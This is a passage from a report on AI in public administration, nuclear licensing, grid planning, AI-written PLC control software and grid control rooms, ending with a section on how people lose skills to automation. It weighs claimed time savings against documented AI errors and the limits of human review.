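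Chalkidis, Hershcovich and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment*, propose a compromise in which a language model handles the conversation with the citizen and a separate program applies legal rules that experts have written out and can inspect. Danish public bodies already use such rule programs to manage cases, but the combined system is a prototype. Writing the rules takes a lot of work, and being able to trace a decision does not guarantee that it is lawful, because the written rule may itself be unlawful, as Robodebt's averaging rule was.

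People affected by a decision need a practical way to challenge it. Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues report in *Governing with AI* that the German state of Schleswig-Holstein lets people lodge an "AI objection", which sends an automated decision to a human to decide afresh. They also report that only 35 countries have a framework for redress when a government AI system harms someone. Australia has strengthened its tribunal's power to report systemic problems. But Carney notes that the tribunal did not detect unlawful automated penalties in the welfare system that Deloitte had reviewed in its report containing invented references. The department itself eventually paused some of the penalties.

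Appeals may reveal even less as systems become more accurate. Suppose a language model decides 20,000 cases a week and gets 2% wrong, or 400. If only one error in 2,000 reaches external review, as with Robodebt, a tribunal would see one every five weeks, and each might look like an isolated mistake. If experienced officials also decided a random 500 of those cases each week, without seeing the model's answers, they could expect to find about ten of its errors.

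## AI in the design, planning and licensing of infrastructure

A mistake in the design of a power station may do no damage for years, so engineers and regulators try to find it in the design documents before the plant runs. AI now helps to write and review some of those documents, and the US government wants it to do much more of the engineering.

### Drafting, simulating and choosing

AI has advanced furthest in drafting, which turns existing engineering work into the documents a regulator requires. US national laboratories have tested it on reactor safety documents, and one of them, PNNL (2026), has studied whether it could speed up safety reports for transporting very small reactors.

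Engineers have used computers for decades to simulate how a design would behave, for example how hot a reactor's fuel would get if a pump stopped. The newer idea is to have AI agents decide which cases to run, set them up and interpret the results. In American nuclear engineering, this is still mainly a research goal.

Engineers interviewed by the American Society of Civil Engineers in 2025 mostly described AI that helps look after existing infrastructure. The city of Memphis trained an AI system to spot potholes in video from cameras on its buses. Michael Miller, an engineer, expected AI to help grid operators use live measurements of wire temperature to send more power down existing lines. Norma Jean Mattei, a former president of the society, said that design and data checking still depended on people. AI has improved a great deal since, but there is little public evidence that it chooses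 the main design features of power stations or grids, such as how many pumps a plant has or how thick a wall is.

The three jobs can overlap. Sleipner's design software only simulated the structure, but its output in effect determined which parts were checked by hand. The weak spot was left off that list, so nobody checked it.

### Gordian's 208 pages

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool made by Everstar, had produced a 208-page nuclear licensing document in one day. The department said a team would typically need four to six weeks.

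In the United States, the Department of Energy can authorise demonstration reactors, while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial ones, and the two agencies require different documents. Gordian's task was to convert a safety analysis written for Department of Energy authorisation into part of an NRC licence application. The reactor was a generic gas-cooled design that has never been built.

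According to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026), experts had already written the main inputs, which were preliminary safety analyses for the reactor, a test facility for very small reactors, and the Idaho National Laboratory site. Gordian could also search federal regulations and the NRC's document archive. Experts wrote instructions for each step that required the tool to rely on sources it could cite and specified what each section had to contain and how the tool should check its own work.

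Gordian then retrieved relevant passages and used them to write chapter 5 of an application, with citations. It also identified information that an NRC application would need but the source documents lacked. The chapter was incomplete because the preliminary analysis was incomplete.

The department said that Gordian has physics and engineering tools and that its output is "computed and verified, not inferred", but did not name any calculation that Gordian ran. Gordian was given the design and did not have to choose one. Converting a finished analysis mostly requires finding the right results and copying them correctly, so the demonstration is good evidence that AI can draft documents but very weak evidence that it can run simulations.

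An expert then checked the chapter for accuracy, consistency, missing information and grammar, and judged it what one would expect of a first version, or "Revision 0 document". The department did not say how long the check took or whether the expert was independent of the project, whose partners included Everstar and Microsoft.

The tool had trouble telling a safety limit from an operating range. Suppose a reactor's coolant normally runs at 700 to 750°C and the safety analysis shows that the fuel is safe up to 900°C. If the document gives 750°C as the safety limit, operators may have to shut down for a harmless fluctuation. If it gives 900°C as the top of the operating range, they could run the plant with no margin. Both numbers would appear in the source documents, so a reader who checked only that each number had a source would miss the mistake.

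The one-day figure also excludes the time experts spend checking the AI's work. If a team needs 25 working days to write the chapter by hand, and the AI needs one day plus ten days of expert review, D is 1 − 11/25, or 0.56. This dependence would be fairly harmless on its own, because an application can usually wait a few weeks. It would be more serious if the company no longer employed anyone who could write the chapter without AI.

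The department plans a pilot using approved safety analyses from companies that volunteer. It also wants an AI "reviewing agent" to check drafts against NRC guidance. A second AI could catch many errors, but it may miss the same kinds of errors as the first.

### A test that published its errors

Idaho National Laboratory described a separate test of a Microsoft tool in much more detail. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes using the tool to draft the opening chapter of a safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor in the laboratory's test building. The tool worked from design descriptions, hazard evaluations and engineering calculations. It ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, because a newer generation had not yet been approved for the government's secure cloud.

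The draft said the building could leak up to 10,500 cubic centimetres of gas per second under test pressure. The actual limit was 5,500, and the draft's figure appeared in none of the sources. The draft described safety systems that belong to other kinds of reactor, and gave a power of 600 megawatts for a building that can host at most 20. It also included some of the AI agents' conversations with each other.

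The laboratory also gave one section of the chapter to two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both got the leak rate right. On a scale of 1 to 5, the Microsoft tool averaged 2.5, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.3 and Claude scored 5 on every measure. GPT-5.2 scored 5 for factual correctness but left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong.

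Even in the section that received full marks, Claude wrote that the protection system uses "2-out-of-4" voting, which normally means that the reactor shuts down if two of four independent channels detect a problem, but then described three channels. There may be a good explanation, such as a fourth channel housed elsewhere, but the evaluators quoted the passage as a success and did not discuss the mismatch. An engineer writing the passage from scratch would probably have asked where the fourth channel was.

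Nuclear safety analysts who read the GPT-4o draft estimated that starting from it would take about half as long as writing the document by hand, but nobody timed the work. The laboratory also had no benchmark, because its template was new and had no public examples.

The people who produced the draft were not nuclear safety specialists, which Sinha Roy and colleagues present as an advantage. This frees specialists for harder work, but it also means that a competent-looking safety document is no longer good evidence that its author understands the reactor.

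### What the regulator still decides

The NRC has to judge the plant whether people or AI wrote the application. In October 2026 its staff finished reviewing Long Mott, a plan for four gas-cooled reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) concluded that the application met the law and the commission's rules, that there was "reasonable assurance" the final design would have an adequate safety margin, and that the applicant was technically and financially qualified to build the plant. A separate advisory committee reviewed the novel features.

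The commission approved construction on 9 November. Martucci (2026) noted in *Another novel nuclear project gets green light to start construction* that the plant still needs an operating licence and will not be finished until well into the 2030s. This leaves several more chances to catch a mistake in the early documents.

A new rule may create more work like Gordian's. On 22 October the NRC decided to let commercial applicants use analyses and test data from demonstration reactors that the energy or defence departments have authorised (Patel, *NRC Finalizes Rule Allowing Reactor Applicants to Use DOE, DOW Demonstration Data*, 2026). Applicants must still show that they comply with NRC requirements and identify any differences in design, site or hazards (Fletcher, *How The U.S. Is Removing Regulatory Hurdles To Increase Nuclear Power*, 2026). The NRC followed up in November with voluntary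 guidance that covers only some of its requirements (Headwaters Wire, *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized*, 2026).

Reusing good analysis avoids pointless repetition, but a tool that converts a document faithfully will also carry over the document's errors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission may be less likely to find them if it concentrates on what has changed since the first approval.

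The regulator has started using AI too. Basia Sall, its deputy chief AI officer, said in June that AI was shortening reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). If the applicant and the regulator use the same model, the review becomes a less independent check.

### How much time AI might save

Everstar says in a press release that it aims to compress nuclear licensing, design, manufacturing and operations "by an order of magnitude", or about tenfold.

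The Department of Energy has cited a study by its National Reactor Innovation Center as showing that AI could cut both drafting and regulatory review by as much as 50%. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, a test plan by Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026), gives this figure as the unmeasured potential of a whole system that links design data to safety documents. The later test of Microsoft's tool produced a similar estimate for drafting but did not examine regulatory review.

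Dave (2026) proposed in *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* that AI agents handle routine exchanges between applicants and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). He and his collaborators at US national laboratories studied more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications and found that 95% of interactions raised no issue that would block approval. An agent that settled these quickly could save a lot of time, provided it could identify the other 5%.

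| Claimed saving | Source of the claim | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One day instead of four to six weeks | Department of Energy | One chapter, before expert review |
| About 50% of drafting time | Sinha Roy and colleagues, test | Experts' estimate after reading one chapter |
| Up to 50% of drafting and review time | Sinha Roy and colleagues, test plan | Stated potential |
| 65% of time and up to 77% of labour | Dave | Estimate for a proposed system |
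| Months of review time | Graham, quoting an NRC official | The regulator's own account |
| Tenfold | Everstar | Company's aim |

NRC reviews have become faster, but AI is only one possible reason. Fletcher reports that a review could once take five years, while Martucci reports that Long Mott's took less than 18 months. A May 2025 presidential order had required the NRC to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and efforts to streamline its rules began under the Biden administration.

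Saving a month on a chapter may also make little difference to when a plant opens. Companies can write several chapters at once, so a faster draft helps only if other work is waiting for it.

If AI helps applicants write faster, it could even slow the regulator's reviews. The test plan reports that the NRC spent over 250,000 staff hours reviewing about two million pages for NuScale, a small reactor design. That is about seven and a half minutes per page. If applicants used AI to submit twice as many pages and the NRC had no more staff time, reviewers would have less than four minutes per page. Irish officials already face a similar problem with parliamentary questions.

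There is still a good case for faster approval. Experts who spend hours on cross-references and formatting have less time for safety, and a country that takes too long to approve power stations may run short of electricity.

### The Energy Department's wider plans

Gordian is part of the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that began in November 2025 and aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade. The Department of Energy has offered $293 million in funding and set the programme 26 challenges, which Nuclear News describes in *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026).

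One challenge is to use AI, with people involved, to design, license, manufacture, build and operate reactors. The goals are to at least double the speed of this work and to cut operating costs by more than half. Another challenge is for AI to automate both safety analyses and documents, and to set up and run large numbers of simulations by itself. The plan includes ways to test the AI's output and record its actions. If the plan succeeds, AI will move from drafting into simulation and design.

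Rian Bahran, the department's deputy assistant secretary for nuclear reactors, told an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in December 2025 that the department was developing software to let AI explore possible designs, model them in 3D and analyse how they might fail. The AI would do this "with minimal human intervention", he said, though still with "humans in the loop". On one slide, he projected less than 5% human intervention during normal operation, according to 404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms*.

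That percentage is hard to interpret because it could refer to working hours, control actions or decisions. A reactor running at steady power may not need much intervention. It matters more whether the staff could take over if something went wrong. At Three Mile Island in 1979, minor equipment failures grew into a partial meltdown in part because operators lacked the information and training to respond correctly.

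Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told 404 Media that the plans amounted to "a concerted effort to move away from humans in the loop". Sofia Guerra, a nuclear safety specialist who attended the talk, feared that small mistakes by AI could cascade into a serious accident, or that people would lose the know-how and safety culture they need to act.

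The department responds that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". This fairly describes the Gordian demonstration, in which people had written the safety analysis and an expert checked the result. It is less convincing as an answer to worries about the longer-term plans. If AI explores the designs and analyses their failures, experts will be validating work that none of them did, and they will need another way to learn how the plant can fail.

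Existing nuclear plants are also adopting AI. In 2026 nearly all of the 94 American reactors had been offered AI for their operations, and most had accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). One product is NIVA, a virtual assistant for the nuclear industry, and a plant can use such an assistant without letting it control anything.

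### Why writing a safety case makes a plant safer

In a longer report for AI Now, Guerra and Khlaaf argue that AI companies misunderstand what nuclear licensing is for. The documents are meant to ensure that the people responsible for a risk understand and control it. A tool that produces the documents without giving those people that understanding would defeat the purpose, even if every page were accurate.

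Suppose an engineer has to justify the claim that a reactor will stay cool if its main pump fails. To argue that a backup pump will start, she has to find out what powers it. She discovers that both pumps get their electricity through the same switchboard, so one fire could disable both. Because she had to write the justification, she found the problem and made the plant safer by moving the backup to a separate supply.

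An AI given the same drawings might also notice the switchboard, and Gordian's ability to find gaps in its sources suggests that it could sometimes do better than a tired engineer. The design improves whether the engineer or the AI reports the problem. But an engineer who traced the cables will also remember them three years later, when someone proposes to move the switchboard.

Only some of the effort is useful. Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases… would AI do any better?*, distinguishes people who produce a good case because of the struggle from people who produce one despite it. (Safety cases are one kind of assurance case.) Tracing the pump's power supply is a struggle that improves the case, while renumbering 200 references is not. AI would be most useful if it removed only the struggle that doesn't help, but a tool that writes whole chapters removes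 both kinds.

People can also lose the benefit of writing safety documents themselves when no AI is involved. The Nimrod's owners had consultants write safety cases that the crews never saw. AI might even help companies that already hire outsiders to write their documents, if it let their own engineers go back to writing them.

Guerra and Khlaaf also doubt that experts can safely correct AI drafts. They cite automation bias, and argue that checking convincing text for subtle errors could take longer than writing it. Their evidence includes an experiment in which AI made experienced programmers 19% slower. That experiment used tools from early 2025, and Idaho's safety analysts expected AI to save a lot of time, though nobody timed them. Guerra and Khlaaf's figures on factual accuracy are also old, and come from a test of short factual questions, not of tools that draft from source documents.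 Their point about understanding does not depend on the experiment or the accuracy figures, because it would still apply to an AI that made no mistakes.

There is hardly any direct evidence on how using language models to write safety arguments affects the people who supervise the work. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), NASA researchers Graydon and Lehman looked for scientific support for the practice. Guerra and Khlaaf report that the two researchers found no study of its effects on supervisors and warned that it might set them up to fail. This lack of evidence counts against confident claims on either side.

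An experiment could settle much of this disagreement. Two groups of engineers would receive the same design, containing several hidden flaws. One group would write the safety case, and the other would correct an AI draft in the same amount of time. Researchers would count the flaws each group found and, six months later, ask both groups how the plant would respond to a failure the safety case did not cover. If the group that corrected the AI draft did as well as the other on both tests, Guerra and Khlaaf's objection would be much weaker.

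Until someone runs that experiment, the best guide to how much understanding engineers could lose is the stage at which AI is used. Gordian converted an analysis that people had already done, so it put little understanding at risk. An AI that performed the failure analysis itself would replace the step in which engineers learn most about the plant.

### Power stations waiting to join the American grid

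The grid operator PJM runs the high-voltage network that serves 67 million people in 13 American states and Washington, DC. A company that wants to connect a new power station has to apply to PJM, which studies how the project would affect the grid. Applications had built up into a long backlog, so PJM now gives priority to projects that are ready to build, and asks developers for money and proof that they control the site before they join the queue.

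PJM (2026) announced in April that the first round under the new process drew 811 applications, with a combined capacity of 220 gigawatts. PJM was using HyperQ, an AI tool from Google's Tapestry project, to help with the paperwork. The tool identifies sections of documents that need further review and helps staff assess them.

By August, PJM had accepted 715 of the projects for study, totaling 201.5 gigawatts of capacity, according to its *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026). The initial screening checked whether applicants had supplied the required technical information and deposits. Studies will take one to two years, depending on the project, and PJM expects to sign the resulting agreements in 2028.

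PJM describes HyperQ as a tool for reviewing application data, and does not claim that it chooses projects or decides what upgrades the grid needs. Without HyperQ, staff could read the documents themselves, though more slowly.

The tool could still affect the outcome if staff concentrate on the sections it flags and overlook a problem in one that it passed, as happened with Sleipner. PJM could measure this by having people read some applications in full without seeing the flags. It expects HyperQ to shorten its studies and plans to evaluate the tool throughout the first round, but has not yet published any results.

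AI may soon be used more directly in engineering. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the Genesis Mission is also funding tools that would support grid operators in real time and speed up the studies that determine whether a new plant could overload existing equipment. An error in one of these studies could matter much more than a missed page in an application.

PJM has good reason to want faster studies. It expects demand to grow by up to 70 gigawatts by 2038, mainly because of data centres, and warns that new supply is not keeping up. But paperwork causes only part of the delay. In August, projects totalling 51 gigawatts already had signed agreements, and many were stalled by state permits or equipment shortages, or were not going ahead.

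## AI-written control software for plants and machines

Engineers have begun to use language models to write the control software that runs plants and machines. A mistake in this software can do damage within minutes. Programming the controls for a mid-sized production plant may take ten engineers more than a year, according to *Spec2Control* (Koziolek, Braun and colleagues, 2025), a study from the engineering company ABB.

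### How a controller runs a pump

A programmable logic controller (PLC) repeats a cycle called a scan, typically every 0.1 to 1 second. In each scan, it reads its sensors, runs its program on the readings, and sets the outputs that switch motors and valves.

Suppose a pump draws water from a tank and will overheat if it runs dry. A sensor reports the water level as a percentage, and the program is:

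```
IF level < 20 THEN pump := OFF
ELSE IF level > 30 THEN pump := ON
```

Between 20% and 30% the pump stays as it was, so it doesn't keep switching on and off when the level hovers around 20%.

This program compiles, meaning that engineering software can translate it into instructions for the controller. It also passes a simple test in which the pump runs when the tester sets the level to 50 and stops when the tester sets it to 15.

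Now suppose the tank holds 10,000 litres, the pump removes 500 litres a minute, nothing flows in, and the sensor sticks at 50%. The pump should stop after six minutes, when the level reaches 20%. But the controller keeps reading 50%, so the pump keeps running and the tank is empty after ten minutes. At ten scans a second, the program runs 2,400 times in the last four minutes, and each time it correctly leaves the pump on for a reading of 50%.

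A separate float switch near the bottom of the tank would solve the problem:

```
IF level < 20 OR float_switch = LOW THEN pump := OFF
ELSE IF level > 30 THEN pump := ON
```

The program could instead stop the pump whenever the reading stays the same for five minutes. That would cause needless stops if water sometimes flows in as fast as the pump removes it. To choose between the two solutions, a programmer has to know how the plant works.

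### From a written requirement to a running program

An engineer starts by giving the language model written requirements. ABB's customers supply from five to more than 500 pages of ordinary prose, which may be vague or incomplete. For example, "Stop the pump below 20%" doesn't specify what should happen if the sensor fails.

The model also needs data about the plant. *From Code Generator to Engineering Companion* (Kersting and Benndorf, 2026) describes an assistant that takes in a plant's list of signals, the names its software uses, its hardware settings and its existing programs. In a test on a machine that sorts coloured metal discs, these documents were not enough, and the researchers also had to explain where the machine stored the discs, what certain sensor signals meant and which way the conveyor ran.

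The model then writes the code, and the tool compiles it. Many drafts fail to compile because each manufacturer's controllers use a different dialect. In *Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents*, Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf (2025) asked each of several models to write 100 programs for Mitsubishi controllers. GPT-5's code compiled 56% of the time, or 87% when the tool gave the model relevant Mitsubishi documentation. Some of the models' code compiled but made no sense.

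Running a control program can reveal mistakes that compiling it misses. *SemaPLC* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI coding tool from the appliance maker Midea and its robotics company KUKA. One task, based on a refinery, required a control setting of 500 when flow was low and 2,500 when the flow sensor failed. The AI's draft compiled but used 2,500 in both situations. The tool found the error by simulating low flow, and the AI corrected it.

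A test run covers only the situations someone tries. A formal checker analyses the program mathematically and can cover every combination of inputs, but it checks only the rules it has been given. It could prove that the first pump program always stops the pump when the reading is below 20%, but the pump could still run dry.

The same AI may also write both the code and the rules used to check it. *PLCWorld* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a gripper that had to release a part onto a receiver. A sensor signal was meant to confirm that the receiver had the part, but the AI took it to mean that the receiver was ready. The program therefore waited for the signal before opening the gripper, so the gripper never opened. The program passed its formal check because the rules contained the same mistake. Some checks also end without an answer. In Tu and colleagues' study, the checker could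 not settle any of the 174 rules for programs that used a common type of timer.

If a check fails, SemaPLC's AI gets up to two attempts to repair the code, and if problems remain the tool reports the job as incomplete. A repair can break something that worked before, so a "verification gate" discards all earlier passing results whenever the code changes and accepts a program only if the current version has met every required criterion. The gate guarantees that the test results belong to the code the engineer receives, but the tests may still be poor.

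Finally, an engineer decides whether to install the program. Kersting and Benndorf's assistant compiles code only when the engineer starts the process and requires a separate confirmation before installing it.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What it could miss in the pump program |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the requirement | The code covers what the engineer asked for | A stuck sensor, if the requirement omits it |
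| Compilation | The code follows the rules of the programming language | A pump that starts at low level instead of stopping |
| Simulation | The outputs are right in the situations tried | A stuck sensor, if the simulated one always works |
| Formal check | The program obeys the written rules | A wrong reading, if the rules assume that readings are right |
| Engineer's approval | A responsible person has accepted the program | Anything the engineer lacks the time or knowledge to notice |

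SemaPLC's developers also wrote a checklist that the AI uses to review its own code. The checklist covers the danger of controlling equipment from a faulty sensor, so it might have caught the problem with the pump.

### Large savings and frequent failures

ABB's tool, Spec2Control, turns prose requirements into diagrams that connect ready-made blocks of control logic. Researchers tested it with GPT-5 on 65 sections of ten invented plants modelled on real ones. It chose the right control strategy every time, made 98.6% of the main connections correctly and got 168 of 173 alarm settings right. They estimated that it would save 94 to 96% of the labour.

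The time saving is an estimate, as nobody timed an engineer doing the work. The researchers estimated that checking the logic of a typical diagram takes 43 minutes, and assumed that drawing one by hand takes two to three times as long, or 86 to 128 minutes. They allowed five minutes for correcting the AI's diagram. Their estimated saving leaves out the 43 minutes of checking, because engineers have to do that with or without AI. If checking is included in both totals, the saving falls to between 63% and 72%. KUKA reports a smaller saving from real work, with AI cutting the time to develop PLC software in its internal projects by 45% on average.

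PLCWorld tests whether AI-written programs can run simulated factory equipment. It has 100 tasks, each run under several conditions. Easy tasks involve a single function, such as steadying a swinging crane hook. Medium tasks combine several functions in one job, and hard tasks require coordinating separate jobs that share equipment. The models wrote each program in one attempt, without tools or feedback.

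| Model | Easy cases | Medium cases | Hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0% | 84.1% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.5% | 82.6% | 13.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.9% | 68.7% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 81.1% | 71.7% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 74.5% | 50.8% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 0.5% | 0.0% |

Kim and colleagues counted safety violations separately, because a program can finish its task and still break a safety rule. Among programs that could run, GPT-5.5's broke a safety rule in 65% of the hard cases about moving machinery and 32% of those about handling materials. Timing can also cause a program to fail. Suppose a program tells a gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then raises the lift. If the gripper is slow, the lift goes up without the part.

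Newer models are far better at these tasks. GPT-4o, from 2024, succeeded in 2% of all cases, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63%. The test did not include stronger models such as Claude Fable 5.2, so the scores for hard cases may already be out of date.

It is less clear how much the coding loop helps. Tu and colleagues found that SemaPLC's tools and instructions raised models' average pass rate on 117 small programs from 55% to 73%. They also adapted the 65 Spec2Control tasks and scored programs by comparing their outputs with those of a correct program. SemaPLC averaged 52 out of 100, while the best rival tool averaged 31. Yet when Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 inside adapted versions of SemaPLC and three other tools, none clearly beat GPT-5.5 alone. One possible reason is that a tool can test a program's outputs without simulating how the equipment responds, so its tests would miss a slow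 gripper.

ABB's high scores and PLCWorld's failures are compatible because the two studies tested different work. Spec2Control connected blocks that engineers had already tested, and its tasks left out start-up and shutdown sequences. The researchers compared its diagrams with approved ones but did not run them. In PLCWorld, the models wrote the code themselves, and that code had to make the equipment do the job.

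AI can also save time even if many of its drafts fail. On ABB's estimates, an engineer needs about 150 minutes to draw and check a typical diagram by hand, and 48 minutes to correct and check the AI's version. Suppose 16% of the AI's drafts fail, as in GPT-5.5's easy cases, and the engineer discards those and starts again by hand. The average time is:

48 + 0.16 × 150 = 72 minutes

If 75% fail, as in the hard cases, the average is about 160 minutes, and the engineer would have been faster without AI. The break-even point is a failure rate of 68%, or higher if engineers can repair some failed drafts. The calculation also assumes that they catch every failure.

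A team that used what it saved on easy work to produce more diagrams would have a D of 1 − 72/150, or 0.52, by the report's earlier formula, even if its engineers kept all their skills.

### Maintaining code that nobody on site wrote

Plants can use the same control software for decades, and the staff who maintain it often did not write it. Suppose a pump won't start although the tank is full. A technician has to work out which condition in the program is stopping it and whether it is safe to override. The technician can ask a colleague who wrote the program, but if an AI wrote it, the engineer who approved it may never have worked out why each condition is there. AI-written licensing documents have the same problem.

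AI-written code may also be less consistent. Koziolek and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 named variables and combined conditions slightly differently each time it ran. Two identical pumps could therefore have programs that look different, and a technician who had learned one would still have to study the other.

AI can help with maintenance too. Kersting and Benndorf designed their assistant to explain existing programs and look for conflicts between safety conditions. This could be especially useful for old code that people wrote but never documented. But if technicians come to need the assistant to understand the pump program, they may not be able to fix the pump when the assistant is unavailable. A company can reduce this risk by running a downloadable model on its own computers, as KUKA does, and by having technicians practise without the assistant (a later section covers the loss of skills).

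The layout of the code also matters to engineers. ABB's engineers liked Spec2Control partly because it produces the kind of diagram they already use. In Kersting and colleagues' study, 86% of the code from a small model trained on Mitsubishi code compiled, compared with 73% for GPT-4.1, when both models had access to the documentation. Users still preferred GPT-4.1 because its code was better structured and came with explanations. A high compilation rate is therefore a poor guide to how easy code will be to maintain.

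For the pump, useful documentation would fit on a page:

- The pump stops below 20% because it overheats when dry.
- The float switch is there because the level sensor can stick.
- A named engineer approved this version after it passed the listed tests.
- Staff can run the pump by hand by following the steps given.

An AI can draft this page, but its explanation may describe what the code was supposed to do instead of what it does. Staff can check the second line by lowering the float switch by hand while the tank is full to see whether the pump stops. None of these studies measured how long technicians take to find a fault in AI-written code, so it is not yet known whether good documentation would make up for the loss of a human author.

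### AI advice in grid control rooms

In a grid control room, AI can advise the operator without controlling any equipment. In 2024 a US government energy laboratory, now called the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), published a design for such an assistant. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *eGridGPT*, describe how it would work:

1. The operator asks a question while the system receives live data from the grid.
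2. A language model suggests possible actions.
3. The system tests them on a "digital twin", a computer simulation of the grid, and passes on the most workable ones.
4. The operator can add a complication, such as a communications failure, and the system runs the simulation again.
5. The system removes any action that could cause serious disruption, such as disconnecting a critical line.
6. The operator reviews the remaining options and makes the decision.

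The design leaves the decision to the operator because eGridGPT is not legally accountable and cannot carry out its own suggestions.

Testing advice on a simulation should catch many of the language model's mistakes. But the simulation relies on data from the grid, so it can fail in the same way as the pump program. If a faulty sensor shows that a busy line has spare capacity, an action that would overload the line may pass the test.

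Most of this design is still research. Choi and colleagues tested the language model only on matching equipment names between two computer models of a grid, which it did in about a minute instead of weeks. In December 2025, Kroposki's *Generative AI for Grid Operations* still listed full automation of the link between eGridGPT and the digital twin as a "next step". NLR's *Super Intelligence for the Power Grid*, a web page updated in October 2026, describes AI agents for grid studies as under development, with human experts approving decisions.

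California ISO, the state's grid operator, already uses AI every night to review requests to take power stations and lines out of service. The operator began with a pilot in 2025, according to its *2025 Year in Review*. The supplier, OATI, first consulted more than 200 of the operator's staff about their work, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The tool now analyses over 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flags anything unusual, according to OATI's Khuhro in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*. Reviewing a day's requests takes about 40 hours of analysts' time, and people still make the final decisions. Khuhro doesn't say how many of those hours the tool saves or how often it misses a problem.

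Staff have some time to notice an error in the nightly analysis, but advice on how to respond to a grid problem can be more urgent. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which gives such advice, as one of the first AI tools of its kind in a control room. It says the use of such tools is "still in its infancy".

Other electricity companies use AI to forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first, as Wilden (2026) reports in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*. One expert told Wilden that most of these companies could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. After a blackout, such a company might not know whether its operators had followed bad advice or ignored good advice.

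## How people lose skills that AI takes over

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper about operators who supervise automatic equipment, mainly in industrial plants. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator then has to handle rare and difficult cases without the everyday practice that used to prepare people for them.

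Bainbridge warned that a skilled operator who has spent years only watching may perform like a beginner. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new temperature with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and the temperature swings around the target. Operators also usually take over because something has gone wrong, and the job then needs more skill than normal.

Knowledge fades too, because people remember best what they use often. Operators learn how a plant behaves by changing something and seeing the result, which a classroom course can't replace. When they take over, they also need to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

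Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to step in. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply her argument to AI agents. They expect people who supervise agents to lose the abilities that supervision requires.

### Rusty staff, untrained newcomers and unfilled posts

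An organisation can lose a skill because experienced staff get rusty, because newcomers never learn it, or because people who have it leave and nobody replaces them. Rusty staff need practice and newcomers need training, but neither helps if the organisation no longer employs enough people to do the work.

Suppose a power company has 20 experienced protection engineers, who set the equipment that disconnects a faulty line. AI now does most of the routine work, so the company trains no replacements, and 10% of the engineers leave each year. After five years it has:

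20 × 0.9⁵ = 11.8

The company has about 12 engineers left. If they are also out of practice and work 20% more slowly without AI, they can do the work of 9.4 of the original engineers, less than half of what the team could once do by hand.

The shortage also takes a long time to fix. If the company starts hiring two graduates a year at that point, and each needs five years to become experienced, only seven of the original engineers will remain when the first two graduates are ready. Bainbridge saw the same danger in 1983 in automated plants that employed former manual operators and were "riding on their skills". Later generations of operators could not be expected to have those skills.

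It is unclear how far AI has already reduced junior hiring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), a review of research on AI and human judgement, notes that employment trends for junior and senior software workers have diverged, but that interest rates, earlier overhiring and tax changes could also explain this. It also cites a study of 25,000 Danish workers that found no significant effect of chatbots on pay or hours after two years.

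### Doctors and pilots working without automation

The best-known evidence that experienced people lose skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. Each doctor had already done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the system arrived, they used it on some days and not on others.

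In the three months before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI. The drop remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

AI may not have caused the drop, because the study compared two periods and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did nearly twice as many colonoscopies as before. Doctors may have hurried, but the researchers could not check this because they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient, which matters more for cancer, did not change.

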